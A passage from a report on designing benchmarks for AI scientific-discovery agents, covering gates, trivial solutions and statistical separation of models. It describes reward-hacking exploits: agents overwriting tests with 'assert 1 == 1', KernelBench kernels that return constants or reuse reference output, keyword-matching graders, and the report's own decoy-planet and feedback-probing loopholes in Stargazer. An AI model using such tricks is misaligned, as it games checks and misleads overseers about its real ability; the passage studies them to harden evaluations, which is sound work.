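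The gravity trials showed the opposite failure, in which an answer is largely right about the system but doesn't fit the data. In one trial the agent noticed that the orbit was slowly rotating, which rules out an exponent of 2, and estimated the exponent at about 2.30. But an orbiting body never comes to rest, so timing errors accumulate. If a submitted law makes the orbital period 0.5% too long, the predicted position is 9 degrees behind after five orbits, a distance of about 16% of the orbit's radius. Chauhan suggests that small errors in the constants caused these failures, but the study hasn't tested that explanation.

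Chauhan had attempted only 23 of the 60 planned trials. One crashed and two gave unreadable equations. Only two of the 30 planned trials with familiar laws were complete, so the results can't show whether familiarity misleads the agent. The overall proportions also depend on which families finished first. More drag trials would have raised the number that passed only prediction, and more gravity trials would have shifted the proportions the other way. The trials do show that both kinds of mismatch occur, at least for this agent.

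### Accurate predictions with little insight

The evaluator knows the true law in Synthetic Universes, but *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu et al., 2026) uses 26 research problems that scientists have only partly solved. The problems come from six fields, including neuroscience, astrophysics and plasma physics. An agent starts from puzzling observations and runs experiments, mostly on simulators, for up to four hours. It then submits an explanation of the mechanism, a program that implements it and a log of its experiments.

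Constraint tests check whether the mechanism respects basic assumptions of the field, and it has to pass all of them. Predictive accuracy measures how well the program predicts held-out data. To test for insight, domain experts helped write 306 yes-or-no questions about what a good mechanism should explain. For example, the problem on Antarctic ice shelves includes a question about whether the mechanism explains why ice deforms differently under compression and extension. Two AI judges answer the questions separately and can run further experiments to check the mechanism's implications.

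The conditioned score for a problem is

(P + I) / (nₚ + nᵢ) if the mechanism passes every constraint test, and 0 otherwise

P is the sum of the prediction scores, each between 0 and 1, and I is the number of insight questions answered "yes". The denominator is the total number of prediction criteria and insight questions. Geng and colleagues average the result over the two judges. The formula has the same mixed form as Bank-World's.

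| | Conditioned score | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems failing constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.8% | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT 6 Astra | 28.7% | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.3% | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.4% | 42.7% | 26.9% | 16 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14.6% | 29.9% | 24.4% | 15 of 26 |
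| Kimi K3 | 12.9% | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 63.7% | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

GPT 6 Astra comes within 1.4 points of the human reference on prediction but trails it by 40.3 points on insight. Expert reviews of the logs suggest one reason. On a problem about how an animal searches for food, an agent adjusted the connection strengths between neurons until its model matched the target response, then presented that model as the mechanism.

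Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT 6 Astra by 13.0 points on insight but by only 1.1 points on the conditioned score. The constraint gate very likely causes most of this drop. Claude Fable 5.1 fails the gate on five more problems than GPT 6 Astra, and each failure cancels all the prediction and insight points that the judge would otherwise have counted. The rest of the drop comes from adding prediction, where the two agents tie, to insight. If insight questions supplied three quarters of the points, the lead would still be about 9.8 points before the gate was applied. Adding prediction could reduce the lead to 1.1 points without the gate only if insight supplied about 8% of the points. With an average of 12 insight questions per problem, that would require more than 100 prediction criteria per problem.

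The remaining lead is too small to rank the two agents. An attempt worth 45% adds 1.7 points to an average over 26 problems, so the order could reverse if both judges changed their constraint verdicts on one such attempt.

The comparison with human scientists has several weaknesses. The human reference is the current state of research on each problem, which took far more than four hours to reach. Some insight questions come from that research, and an agent gets no credit for a valid finding that the questions don't cover. But the experts thought the AI judges were too generous in some cases. Claude Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4% to 22.7% when the judges had no access to the simulators, so much of its credit depended on judges working out consequences that the agent had not established.

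Agents may also miss insights because they don't know which ones to look for. When Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two problems, insight's contribution to the model's conditioned score rose by 32.5 points on one and 15.8 on the other. Geng and colleagues point out that scientists facing a new phenomenon don't have such a list.

### Scoring equations for accuracy and form

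*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 22 simulated worlds with unusual physics, such as hidden particles or forces that change over time. For each world, an agent submits a law of motion and a written explanation, and both must pass. The law's squared error must be below 10% of the variance of the test trajectories, and an AI judge using an expert-written rubric must give the explanation a score of at least 0.9. The strongest of the eleven models tested pass about half the worlds. The model with the lowest prediction error does not have the highest explanation score.

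Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, published newer results in November. They compared several ways of organising an agent's work, with the same underlying model each time. ReAct is a plain loop of reasoning and acting, Popper adds tests meant to refute the current hypothesis, and EpiCompass keeps a record of hypotheses and the evidence for and against them. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, the results on DiscoverPhysics were:

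| Method | Mean prediction error | Mean explanation score | Joint pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.121 | 0.539 | 6.1% |
| Popper | 0.120 | 0.503 | 15.2% |
| EpiCompass | 0.012 | 0.506 | 15.2% |

EpiCompass has a tenth of Popper's error but the same joint pass rate. ReAct has about the same error as Popper and better explanations on average, but a lower joint pass rate. These joint rates are imprecise because they correspond to only two passes in 33 attempts for ReAct and five for each of the others.

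NewtonBench reports accuracy and form as separate scores. It has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, according to Wiemann and colleagues, and each contains an altered textbook law. The agent chooses inputs, observes the outputs and submits a formula. Symbolic accuracy is the share of submissions that have the correct form, even if the fitted constants are slightly off. The numerical error compares the submitted formula f̂ with the true law f at n test inputs:

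RMSLE = √{(1/n) Σ [log(1 + |f̂(xᵢ)|) − log(1 + |f(xᵢ)|)]²}

Yu and colleagues report a best result of 72.1% symbolic accuracy, for EpiCompass with Muse-Glimmer-30B. Accuracy falls to 16.7% when a hard law is embedded in a complex system. With the same model, Popper reduces ReAct's error from 0.572 to 0.408 but leaves symbolic accuracy at 66.5%. They tested only three relatively light models, so stronger ones may well score higher.

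In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) found a similar pattern with two older models on medium-difficulty tasks. Their method gives an agent automatic diagnostics and a program that selects measurements. For GPT-4.1 with access to Python, the method reduced the mean error from 0.626 to 0.149 but raised symbolic accuracy only from 37.5% to 43.1%. Symbolic accuracy did not change in ten of the twelve areas of physics.

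They also found weaknesses in both scores. Symbolic accuracy is judged by a language model, which does not prove that two formulas are equivalent. The numerical error ignores signs, so a law that predicts attraction where there is repulsion can score perfectly. It can also leave out inputs for which a formula gives no answer. One submission gave predictions for only 770 of 4,259 valid test points and still received a finite error of 0.957. The 1 inside each logarithm also hides errors in small values. A prediction of 0.01 where the truth is 0.001 is wrong by a factor of ten but contributes a difference of only 0.009.

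The result also depends on how strictly the correct form is defined. Yuh and colleagues distinguish strict recovery, which requires the same functional form as the true law, from containment, which also accepts a broader family that includes it. For example, the family of quadratic formulas contains every straight line, because the coefficient of the squared term can be zero. On NewtonBench, Kabra and colleagues' system often chose a family that contained the true law but never passed strict recovery in this comparison.

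In a controlled test by Yuh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 chose among 12 candidate laws, one of which was correct, and estimated the constants. It identified the correct law in 79.3% of runs. When a statistical program kept each chosen law but re-estimated the constants, the prediction error fell by 40% while identification stayed at 79.3%. When the program also chose the law, identification rose to 84.8% across four benchmarks, although it fell from 90.0% to 78.6% on NewtonBench. These rates would probably be lower if the agent had to propose the correct law itself.

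Huang and colleagues measured how far fit and scientific validity agree on real data. Their benchmark has 118 problems from published research, each with a rubric that checks physical limits and other requirements. They compared pairs of models that differed in fit on the same problem. The better-fitting model was also more valid in 53.6% of 9,279 comparisons, counting ties in validity as half an agreement. Chance would give 50%, and counting ties this way pulls the figure towards that level. Even when the difference in fit was large, agreement reached only 66.4%.

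### Is an accurate prediction enough?

Someone who needs forecasts only under conditions like those in the tests may not care whether the drag exponent is right. Kevin Murphy's *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) therefore scores forecasts under new interventions and does not require the submitted equation to match the true one. Ji and colleagues go further and argue that a benchmark should judge predictions rather than formulas, because different formulas can describe the same system. Strictly comparing formulas would reject correct answers that look different.

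The Unsatz benchmark makes prediction difficult with hidden tests that use starting conditions outside the normal range, interventions the agent could not try, and runs up to ten times longer than usual. For most systems, a program passes only if its error on the hardest group of tests is below a tenth of the system's own variation. GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models each solved 17 to 24.

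The nine models passed 230 of 720 attempts. In 224 of those passes, the terms in the program's equations differed from those in the true program, and in 25 the number of hidden variables was wrong. An additional gate requiring identical terms would have reduced the joint pass rate from 32% to less than 1%. Many of the programs it would have rejected were good enough for almost any use.

Some of the differences matter. In one simulated ecosystem, two populations compete through two hidden resources. GPT 6 Astra's program passed with an error of 0.091 but differed from the true program in which population depletes which resource. Someone who relied on it to protect one resource might reduce the wrong population.

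Whether prediction is enough depends on how people will use the model. A linear pendulum law is adequate within the tested angles but risky beyond them, and it is the wrong answer to a question about the law itself. A benchmark that claims to measure scientific discovery needs an identification gate that checks the features that matter for its purpose. If the gate checks too few, it can pass a useless model. For example, on a network with twelve nodes, DeepSeek and GPT 6 Astra both found all 16 connections, but DeepSeek used linear equations and had an error of 0.97, compared with 0.094 for GPT 6 Astra.

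### Checking whether the data can decide

An identification gate is unfair if the data can't distinguish the true system from the alternatives. Synthetic Universes includes a family of tasks with a badly defined target, in which the agent had to find a quantity that stays constant. Several agents independently found sv², an energy-like quantity that the designer hadn't intended but that was constant to within numerical error. None of the completed attempts in the family passed the mechanism test. Chauhan excludes the family from the main conclusions until the tasks pass a check for such unintended answers.

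An identifiability check tests whether the data contained enough information before anyone blames the agent for a failure. Chauhan's version fits both the familiar family of laws and a broader family that includes the altered law, then compares them with a variant of the BIC, which Stargazer also uses:

BIC = N ln(E + ε) + k ln N

N is the number of observations, E is the mean squared error, k is the number of fitted parameters, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The broader family always fits at least as well but has an extra parameter. With 200 observations, the penalty for that parameter is ln 200 ≈ 5.3 points, so the broader family is chosen only if it reduces the mean squared error by more than about 2.6%. The fitted law must also pass the predictive test. Chauhan had not finished this check when the study appeared, so some of the failures may be due to uninformative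 data.

Ji and colleagues completed a similar check. They accept a system only if its true program, fitted to experiments within the agent's budget, passes the prediction tests. After each failed attempt, they also fitted the true program to the data that the agent had bought:

| Result of fitting the true program | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Passes from random starting values | 268 (55%) |
| Passes only from the true values | 180 (37%) |
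| Does not pass | 42 (9%) |

In more than half of the failures, the agent had enough data to fit a correct program but didn't find one. The 37% are harder to interpret, because no investigator would know the true values in advance. The 9% don't necessarily excuse the agent, because it chose its own experiments and the budget allowed for better ones. In benchmarks where the agent chooses its experiments, a fair check has to consider the experiments that were available as well as those the agent ran.

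Passing this check shows that the true program can predict well from the data, but rival programs may also predict well. The 224 successful programs with different terms show how many alternatives can remain. To show that an answer is unique, an evaluator would have to rule out every serious alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Chauhan's check compares only two families, so it could favour the altered law over the familiar one even if a third law fitted equally well.

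With real data, the true law may be unknown. EurekaBench avoids this problem by evaluating what a mechanism explains, but it relies on AI judges. A gate could instead accept every law that the data cannot exclude, but it may then accept too much. Containment has a similar weakness. A polynomial with ten coefficients contains every straight line and every parabola, so an agent that submits such a polynomial has not shown which line or parabola is the law.

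## Which trivial solutions do the gates exclude, and which get through?

Before any language model attempts the tasks, a designer can check whether a set of gates would accept trivial solutions. For each gate, the designer looks for the submission that passes it with the least of the work the task is supposed to test, then checks which of the other gates reject that submission. If none do, the benchmark would count a trivial solution as a success.

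Here is the test applied to Stargazer's four gates, with invented submissions:

| Submission | Residual gate | BIC gate | Count gate | Match gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line with no planets | passes if the signal is weak | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitted curve made of ten planets | passes | passes if the signal is strong | fails | fails |
| Guessed number of planets with tiny amplitudes | passes if the signal is weak | fails | passes if the guess is right | fails |
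| Nothing | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The flat line fails the BIC gate because the gate requires an improvement over a flat line. A ten-planet submission has 50 adjustable parameters, enough to fit most of the noise in a few dozen observations, but it fails the count gate because no simulated star has more than four planets. A submission with the correct number of planets but tiny amplitudes passes the count gate and fails the BIC gate, because the planets add to the BIC penalty without improving the fit. At least two gates reject each of these submissions, so they would still fail if one gate had a bug.

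An agent that does nothing scores zero on Stargazer because every task requires it to submit a planetary system, but it can do well on a benchmark where the right response is sometimes to change nothing.

### Passing by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and used it to audit ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, such as shortcuts that let an agent succeed without the intended ability, and seven had flaws in how they judged the outcome. One item on the checklist is to publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only GAIA did this, by reporting results for a search engine.

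τ-bench (tau-bench), another of the ten, tests customer service agents for an airline and a shop. It has two gates. The database must end up in the expected state, and on some tasks the agent's replies must also contain a required piece of text. Some customers ask for things that company policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The expected database is then the original one, and often there is no required text. An agent that ends the conversation immediately passes both gates.

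Zhu and colleagues found that this agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the shop tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks. A second trivial agent, which printed the entire database, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks. It gained the extra points on tasks where the required text was copied from the database, so a search of its output was bound to find that text.

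Requiring an agent to succeed on several runs of the same task doesn't expose either trivial agent. A real agent's score usually falls because its behaviour varies between runs. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so its score stays at 38% however many runs it has to pass. A third gate could exclude the do-nothing agent by checking that the agent looked up the booking or told the customer why a refund was impossible.

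Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since added a broad set of fixes suggested by users. The *τ-bench (airline, original)* page on Princeton's agent leaderboard lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The leaderboard also offers a 26-task version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the tasks that had faults such as wrong answer keys or impossible dates.

The do-nothing agent may still pass some tasks after faulty ones are corrected, because the right answer to some valid tasks is a refusal. A copy of the newer τ²-bench on Hugging Face still includes airline tasks in which the agent must refuse a cancellation. A silent agent can pass these tasks unless the grader also checks for the refusal.

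Leaked answers are harder for gates to catch, because a copied answer passes as easily as one the agent worked out. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard's maintainers announced on its *TAU-bench Airline* page the removal of one agent's results because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test set.

### Gates with a common weakness

Adding gates helps only if they fail in different ways. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, runs tests that simulate a user's workflow. The test files were in a password-protected ZIP archive that the agent could access. The agent couldn't read the files without the password, but it could list their names and overwrite them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the tests with `assert 1 == 1`, which is always true, and score 100% without solving any task. More tests in the same archive wouldn't have helped.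 The tests have to run from a copy that the agent can't change.

A second gate can even make a trivial solution look better. The task in KernelBench is to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, to replace code that uses the PyTorch library. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *KernelBench* page, the main score counts a kernel only if it is correct and faster than the original by more than a chosen factor. The correctness gate compares the kernel's outputs with the original's on random inputs.

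Zhu and colleagues point out that the output of some of the functions hardly depends on those inputs. One task computes the mean of a softmax, which turns n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so the mean is always 1/n. A kernel that returns 1/n without reading its input is therefore always correct on this task. It is also extremely fast because it does no work, so the speed gate can't reject it.

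The random inputs also varied only in their values, not in shape or memory layout. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini to find flaws in a sample of kernels and write more tests. They checked these tests by hand and ran them on a published collection of kernels from the company Sakana AI. KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

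In his talk *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, Daniel Kang, who co-wrote the checklist, describes the result differently, saying that 31% of the kernels graded as correct were wrong. The two descriptions agree only if the audit was limited to kernels that had passed the original tests. If KernelBench had accepted 80% of the kernels, an overestimate of 31 points would mean that 49% of all the kernels were correct, while an error rate of 31% among the accepted ones would mean that about 55% were.

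*KernelBench v0.1*, an update by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, made the tasks and tests more robust. It also lists common tricks models used, such as calling existing library routines instead of writing a kernel, or writing a kernel but never using it.

The update didn't stop every invalid kernel. *Reward hacking in LLM-generated kernels* (Wafer, January 2026) described a kernel from the company's own KernelBench run that appeared to be 104 times faster than the original. The kernel was reading garbage from memory, and it passed every check until Wafer added a determinism check, which tests whether repeated runs give the same result.

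Martínez and Sorensen (2026) review other exploits. Some kernels reused the output the reference program had left in memory, and others used extra processing streams to appear faster than they were. One research team responded to the first exploit by running the submitted kernel before the reference program, so there was no answer to copy.

Designers can also test the gates. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes an automatic auditor that runs kernels known to be correct, broken or deceptive through the project's two verifiers. It counts false passes, where a verifier accepts a bad kernel, and false fails, where it rejects a good one. Counting false fails extends the lowest-effort submission test, which looks only for false passes.

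The benchmark CVE-Bench counts an attack on a website as successful if the agent achieves any one of several goals, so a trivial solution needs only one loose check to pass. For one type of attack, the grading program only looked for the command SLEEP in the database log, whether or not the database had executed it. An agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, which inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points before Zhu and colleagues corrected the check. When an evaluation requires every check to pass, a single gate that rejects the trivial solution is enough to stop it.

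### Loopholes in Stargazer's match score

Stargazer's gates are much better at rejecting worthless submissions than partly correct ones. The calculations below are this report's own and use the formulas that Liu and colleagues published. Their program may differ from those formulas.

Under these formulas the count gate is redundant. The match score loses 0.25 for each planet too many or too few, so a wrong number of planets already fails the match gate. Liu and colleagues, however, write that a model may pass the match gate while failing the count gate, and that the match score leaves out unmatched planets, which the count gate handles separately.

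The paper's failed example supports the formula over the text's description. GPT-5-mini submitted two planets for a system with three and received a match score of −0.008. Without the penalty, the score is an average of exponentials, which cannot be negative, so the program must have subtracted something. If the program worked as the text describes, an agent that found two of three planets accurately could pass the match gate, and only the count gate would reject the submission.

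A more serious problem is that the program removes hopeless pairs from the average. The distance between true planet i and submitted planet j is

dᵢⱼ = 4 × RMS(vᵢ − vⱼ)/Kᵢ + |ln(Pⱼ/Pᵢ)| + ½|ln(Kⱼ/Kᵢ)| + ½|eⱼ − eᵢ|

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the velocity curves that the planets produce on their own, and P, K and e are their periods, amplitudes and eccentricities. The program drops any pair with a distance above 5. With three planets, making the worst one slightly worse can turn a fail into a pass:

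| Distances of the three planets | Average over remaining pairs | Average over true planets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.05, 4.9 | 0.64 (fail) | 0.64 (fail) |
| 0.05, 0.05, 5.1 | 0.95 (pass) | 0.63 (fail) |

An agent could use this to pass all four gates without finding every planet. Suppose a star has one planet with an amplitude of 20 m/s and another with an amplitude of 2.5 m/s and a period of 100 days. The measurement noise is 2 m/s. The agent finds only the strong planet and adds a decoy with an amplitude of 0.025 m/s and a period of 10 days.

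If both weak signals come from circular orbits, the decoy's distance from the missing planet is about 2.8 for the velocity curve, 2.3 for the period and 2.3 for the amplitude. The total, 7.4, exceeds 5, so the program drops the pair. If the strong planet's distance is 0.05, the match score is 0.95. The count gate accepts the submission because it contains two planets. The missing signal raises the residual to only about 1.3 times the noise, within the limit of 1.5, and the strong planet makes the model fit much better than a flat line. The submission passes even though the agent missed one of the two real planets.

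The last column of the table uses a stricter variant that Liu and colleagues give in their appendix:

S = (1/|T|) Σ exp(−dᵢⱼ) − 0.25 × |true number − submitted number|

The sum still covers only the remaining pairs, but the program divides it by |T|, the number of true planets. The submission with the decoy then scores 0.48 and fails. In a system of up to four planets, missing one limits the score to 0.75, so the variant closes the loophole on all the simulated tasks. On the real task with seven planets, six perfect matches and one decoy could still score 0.86.

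Liu and colleagues kept the looser version because current models rarely submit such partly matched systems, but they recommend the stricter one as models improve. If such submissions are as rare as they say, the loophole has had little effect on the published scores. It could matter more if Stargazer is used for training, as they also propose, because training reinforces whatever behaviour passes.

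### The price of an extra planet

The BIC gate, which Liu and colleagues say penalises models with too many parameters, does so only weakly. With 75 observations, the five parameters of an extra planet raise the BIC penalty by 5 × ln 75, or about 22 points. In the successful GPT-5.2 attempt, the two-planet model beat the flat line by 513 points per observation, or about 38,500 points in total. The agent could have added more than 1,700 useless planets before the BIC gate rejected the model.

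Comparing the submission with the best model that has one planet fewer would be a much stricter test. Each planet would then have to reduce the squared error, measured in units of the squared uncertainty, by more than its 22-point penalty. The classical baseline pipeline works this way, adding a planet only if doing so improves the BIC by more than 10 points. In Stargazer itself, nearly all rejections of spurious planets come from the match and count gates.

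The gate may be even weaker on real data. Seven of the 20 real tasks combine measurements from several instruments. The submitted model has a separate zero point for each instrument, while Liu and colleagues describe the flat line as a single constant. If the program follows that description, a model with useless planets could beat the flat line just by accounting for differences between the instruments. Every submission on the real tasks passed the BIC gate, although strong planetary signals could explain many of those passes.

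### Finding the answer through feedback

The residual and BIC verdicts that Stargazer returns after each submission provide no new information about the star, because the agent can calculate both quantities from the measurements it has. They are mainly useful for catching formatting mistakes. The count and match verdicts depend on the hidden answer, so each one gives the agent information that isn't in its data.

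An agent can use the count verdict to find the number of planets by trial and error, submitting one planet, then two, then three. The simulated stars have at most four planets, so if all three submissions fail the count gate, there are four. The agent then has seven of its ten submissions left for improving the orbits on Hard tasks, and two of five on Medium tasks.

An agent can do even less astronomy by combining this search with decoys. It fits the strongest planet, then adds one negligible planet at a time until it passes the count gate. If the planets it missed are weak enough that it also passes the residual gate, it passes the task within four submissions.

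Repeated submissions also raise scores when an agent isn't searching systematically, because only the best one counts. If each submission had an independent 5% chance of passing, ten submissions would have a 40% chance of at least one pass. Real submissions are far from independent, since agents often resubmit nearly the same answer, as GPT-5-mini did.

The published pass rates don't show how much the feedback helped. Reporting the first-submission pass rate alongside the final one would give an estimate. Stargazer could also keep reporting the fit verdicts and withhold the other two until the end.

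### Sealed data and separate physical checks

*ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) describes a platform where an agent receives measurements from a physical system and submits several candidate formulas for it. The agent must recommend one before the platform calculates any test errors, and it never gets feedback from the test data. If all its candidates are incomplete or inconsistent, it gets one chance to correct them.

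After each run, the platform also searched the agent's files and conversation for values from the test data. This check was sensible because the agent had searched the web in 27 of the 30 runs. It flagged 16 numbers in seven runs, and Derner and colleagues traced all of them to the agent's own calculations or to the data it was allowed to use.

A separate part of the platform checks physical requirements. In one experiment, a motor turns a vertical disc that has an off-centre weight, while a felt pad adds friction. The agent has to find a formula f(θ, ω, u) for the disc's angular acceleration, where θ is the angle from the lowest position of the weight, ω is the speed of rotation and u is the motor voltage. The platform checks three requirements:

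- The angle must change at the rate ω.
- With the disc at rest and the motor off, the acceleration must be zero or point towards the lowest position, so f(θ, 0, 0) × θ ≤ 0.
- A higher voltage must never reduce the acceleration.

Derner and colleagues compared the agent with two standard programs that search for formulas, PySR and PySINDy. They ran each program with its default settings and again with settings closer to the agent's conditions, such as access to sine functions for PySR. They also ran the agent without a description of the system or any requirements. All the standard programs' formulas violated the second requirement:

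| | Mean test error (radians) | Formulas violating the second requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with description and requirements | 0.0417 | 0 of 5 |
| Agent without them | 0.0408 | 5 of 5 |
| PySR, default settings | 0.1440 | 5 of 5 |
| PySR, adjusted settings | 0.0363 | 5 of 5 |
| PySINDy, default settings | 0.2668 | 1 of 1 |
| PySINDy, adjusted settings | 0.2692 | 1 of 1 |

PySR with adjusted settings had the lowest mean error, although its lead over the agent is smaller than the variation between the agent's runs. Choosing by test error alone could therefore have favoured a formula in which the disc starts to move from rest at its lowest position without power. These PySR formulas violated the requirement only slightly, but it has no tolerance, so even a tiny constant term breaks it.

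The results show that an accurate fit doesn't guarantee the required physical property, and that an agent told about the requirement can meet it with little or no loss of accuracy. They don't show that the agent understands the physics better than the two standard programs. Neither program was given the requirements, and in all five runs where the agent wasn't given them either, its recommended formulas broke the same requirement.

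Trivial formulas can also meet physical requirements. The formula f = 0 describes a disc that never speeds up or slows down. Together with the correct relation between angle and speed, it satisfies all three requirements exactly. ASPIRE ranks formulas by test error but sets no maximum error, so this one would be eligible but rank very low. A benchmark that reported only whether formulas met the requirements would count it as a success.

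The platform also can't always determine whether a formula meets a requirement. It first searches for a proof and, if it finds none, tests the formula at 10,000 points. Across the three requirements and the agent's 22 candidate formulas, it found 30 proofs and no violations, and left 36 checks unresolved. Only a demonstrated violation excludes a formula, so an unresolved check has the same effect as a pass. If a formula broke a requirement in one ten-thousandth of the range, 10,000 randomly chosen points would miss the violation about 37% of the time.

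## Does the joint rule separate models better than a single metric?

A joint pass rate doesn't necessarily separate models better than a single metric, even though excluding trivial solutions makes a pass more meaningful. Adding a gate can widen or shrink the gap between two models, depending on how often they pass and whether the same model is ahead at every gate. In Stargazer, pass/fail results on Easy tasks are almost the same under the joint rule as under the match gate alone, and on Hard tasks every model scores near zero under the joint rule.

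### Measuring the gap between two models

If model A passes a share a of its n attempts and model B passes a share b of its own n attempts, their separation is

D = (a − b) / √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n]

The denominator is the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if someone repeated the evaluation. It is the square root of the sum of the two models' squared standard errors, the same rule that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) applies to coding agents. By convention, a D of about 2 or more counts as evidence of a real difference. Pass rates of 80% and 60% over 50 attempts each give a D of about 2.2, and four times as many attempts would double it to about 4.5. D grows with the square root of n, so dividing it by √n gives a value that depends only on the pass rates.

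The formula treats all attempts as independent, although both models usually attempt the same tasks. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a paired version, which subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error from the spread of these differences. The paired standard error is smaller when both models tend to do badly on the same questions. Repeated runs of one task make the true standard error larger than the formula's, because their results are similar. If three runs of a task always ended the same way, 60 attempts on 20 tasks would contain only as much information as 20, and the true standard error would be 1.7 times the formula's.

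Leaderboards often report differences smaller than their tests can detect. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues to fix. Their test could reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 percentage points or more, but the largest gap between adjacent entries in the top ten was 1.4 points. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) likewise concludes that close ranks often don't support naming a winner.

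A large D is useful only if the better model scores higher, as the definition of signal in *Signal and Noise* requires. With several gates, "better" needs a definition, because one model may fit data more closely while the other identifies more systems.

### Four worked comparisons

The table gives D/√n for four pairs of models and two gates. In the first three rows, the gates are independent for each model. In the last row, every attempt that passes identification also passes fit.

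| Pass rates at fit and identification | One gate | Joint rule | Average of both gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 against 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 against 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 against 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.69, in opposite directions | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 against 0.7 and 0.3, nested | fit 0.37, identification 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

In the first row, the joint pass rates are 0.81 and 0.49. The second gate widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.32, while the standard error grows by only 16%. An evaluator would need 29 attempts per model to reach a D of 1.96 with one gate, and 16 with the joint rule.

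In the second row, the joint rates are 0.09 and 0.0225. The evaluator needs 88 attempts per model, up from 58 with one gate, because the gap between the pass rates shrinks from 0.15 to 0.07 and the standard error shrinks more slowly. This happens even though the stronger model now passes four times as often as the weaker one, up from twice as often. When both pass rates are low, cutting both to a quarter roughly halves D.

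The models in the third pair have opposite strengths. Both have a joint rate of 0.45, so the joint rule cannot separate them however many attempts are run, although each gate on its own separates them easily. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) argues for reporting such profiles as separate scores, since agents with equal overall scores may fail in different ways once people use them. The paper presents this as an untested hypothesis.

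In the nested example, the joint verdict always matches the stricter gate's verdict. That gate is less informative than the fit gate, so the joint rule separates the models less well than the fit gate would alone.

The first two rows are examples of a general result. Suppose two closely matched models pass each of two independent gates at a rate of about p, and one model is slightly ahead at both. The joint rule's D is then 2√(p/(1 + p)) times that of a single gate, which is an improvement only if p is above one third. With four such gates, p must be above about 49%. The average of the two gates has a D √2 times that of one gate at any pass rate, so it always separates closely matched models better than the joint rule does. The joint rule can have a higher D than the average when the models are far apart. If one model passes each gate at a rate of 0.99 and the other at 0.5, D is 1.60 for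 the joint rule and 1.36 for the average, but such models are easy to tell apart by any method.

Adding a gate that both models pass equally often always makes the joint rule less sensitive, because it in effect discards some of each model's successes at random. If the models pass the added gate at a rate q and the first gate at about p, D is multiplied by √[q(1 − p)/(1 − pq)], which is 0.82 when q = 0.8 and p = 0.5.

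The joint rule has a clear advantage when two models differ in how often they pass the gates on the same runs. If two models have identical pass rates at each gate but joint pass rates of 50% and 30%, the joint rule gives a D/√n of 0.29, while any single gate or the average of the gates gives zero.

### When combining criteria changes the ranking

If every criterion ranks the models in nearly the same order, the method of combining the criteria hardly changes the overall ranking. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of analytical tasks with several stages, recalculated its scores using 11 other methods, including the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. The leader and the top three stayed the same under all of them, and no agent moved more than two places. The rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

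*ClawProBench* (2026) ranked its 66 results by correctness alone and by the full composite score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, but one model moved 46 places between them.

*AIChipBench* (2026) multiplies each agent's success rates on two tracks, one for producing a correct chip design and one for meeting targets on power, performance and area. If the tracks are independent, the product is the chance that an agent succeeds on both with one attempt at each. *AIChipBench* also split the data into halves 200 times to test whether its ranking would reproduce. Sol 5.6 and Fable 5.1 ranked above the other two agents in both halves of every split. Which of those two came first depended on how the tracks were combined. More attempts would not settle their order, because it depends on how much each track should count.

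### Why difficulty matters

Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for examinations, explains why the same gate can help with one pair of models and hurt with another. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty b on the same scale:

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. A model one unit above that passes 73% of the time, and a model three units above passes 95% of the time. A small difference in ability changes the pass rate most when ability is close to the task's difficulty.

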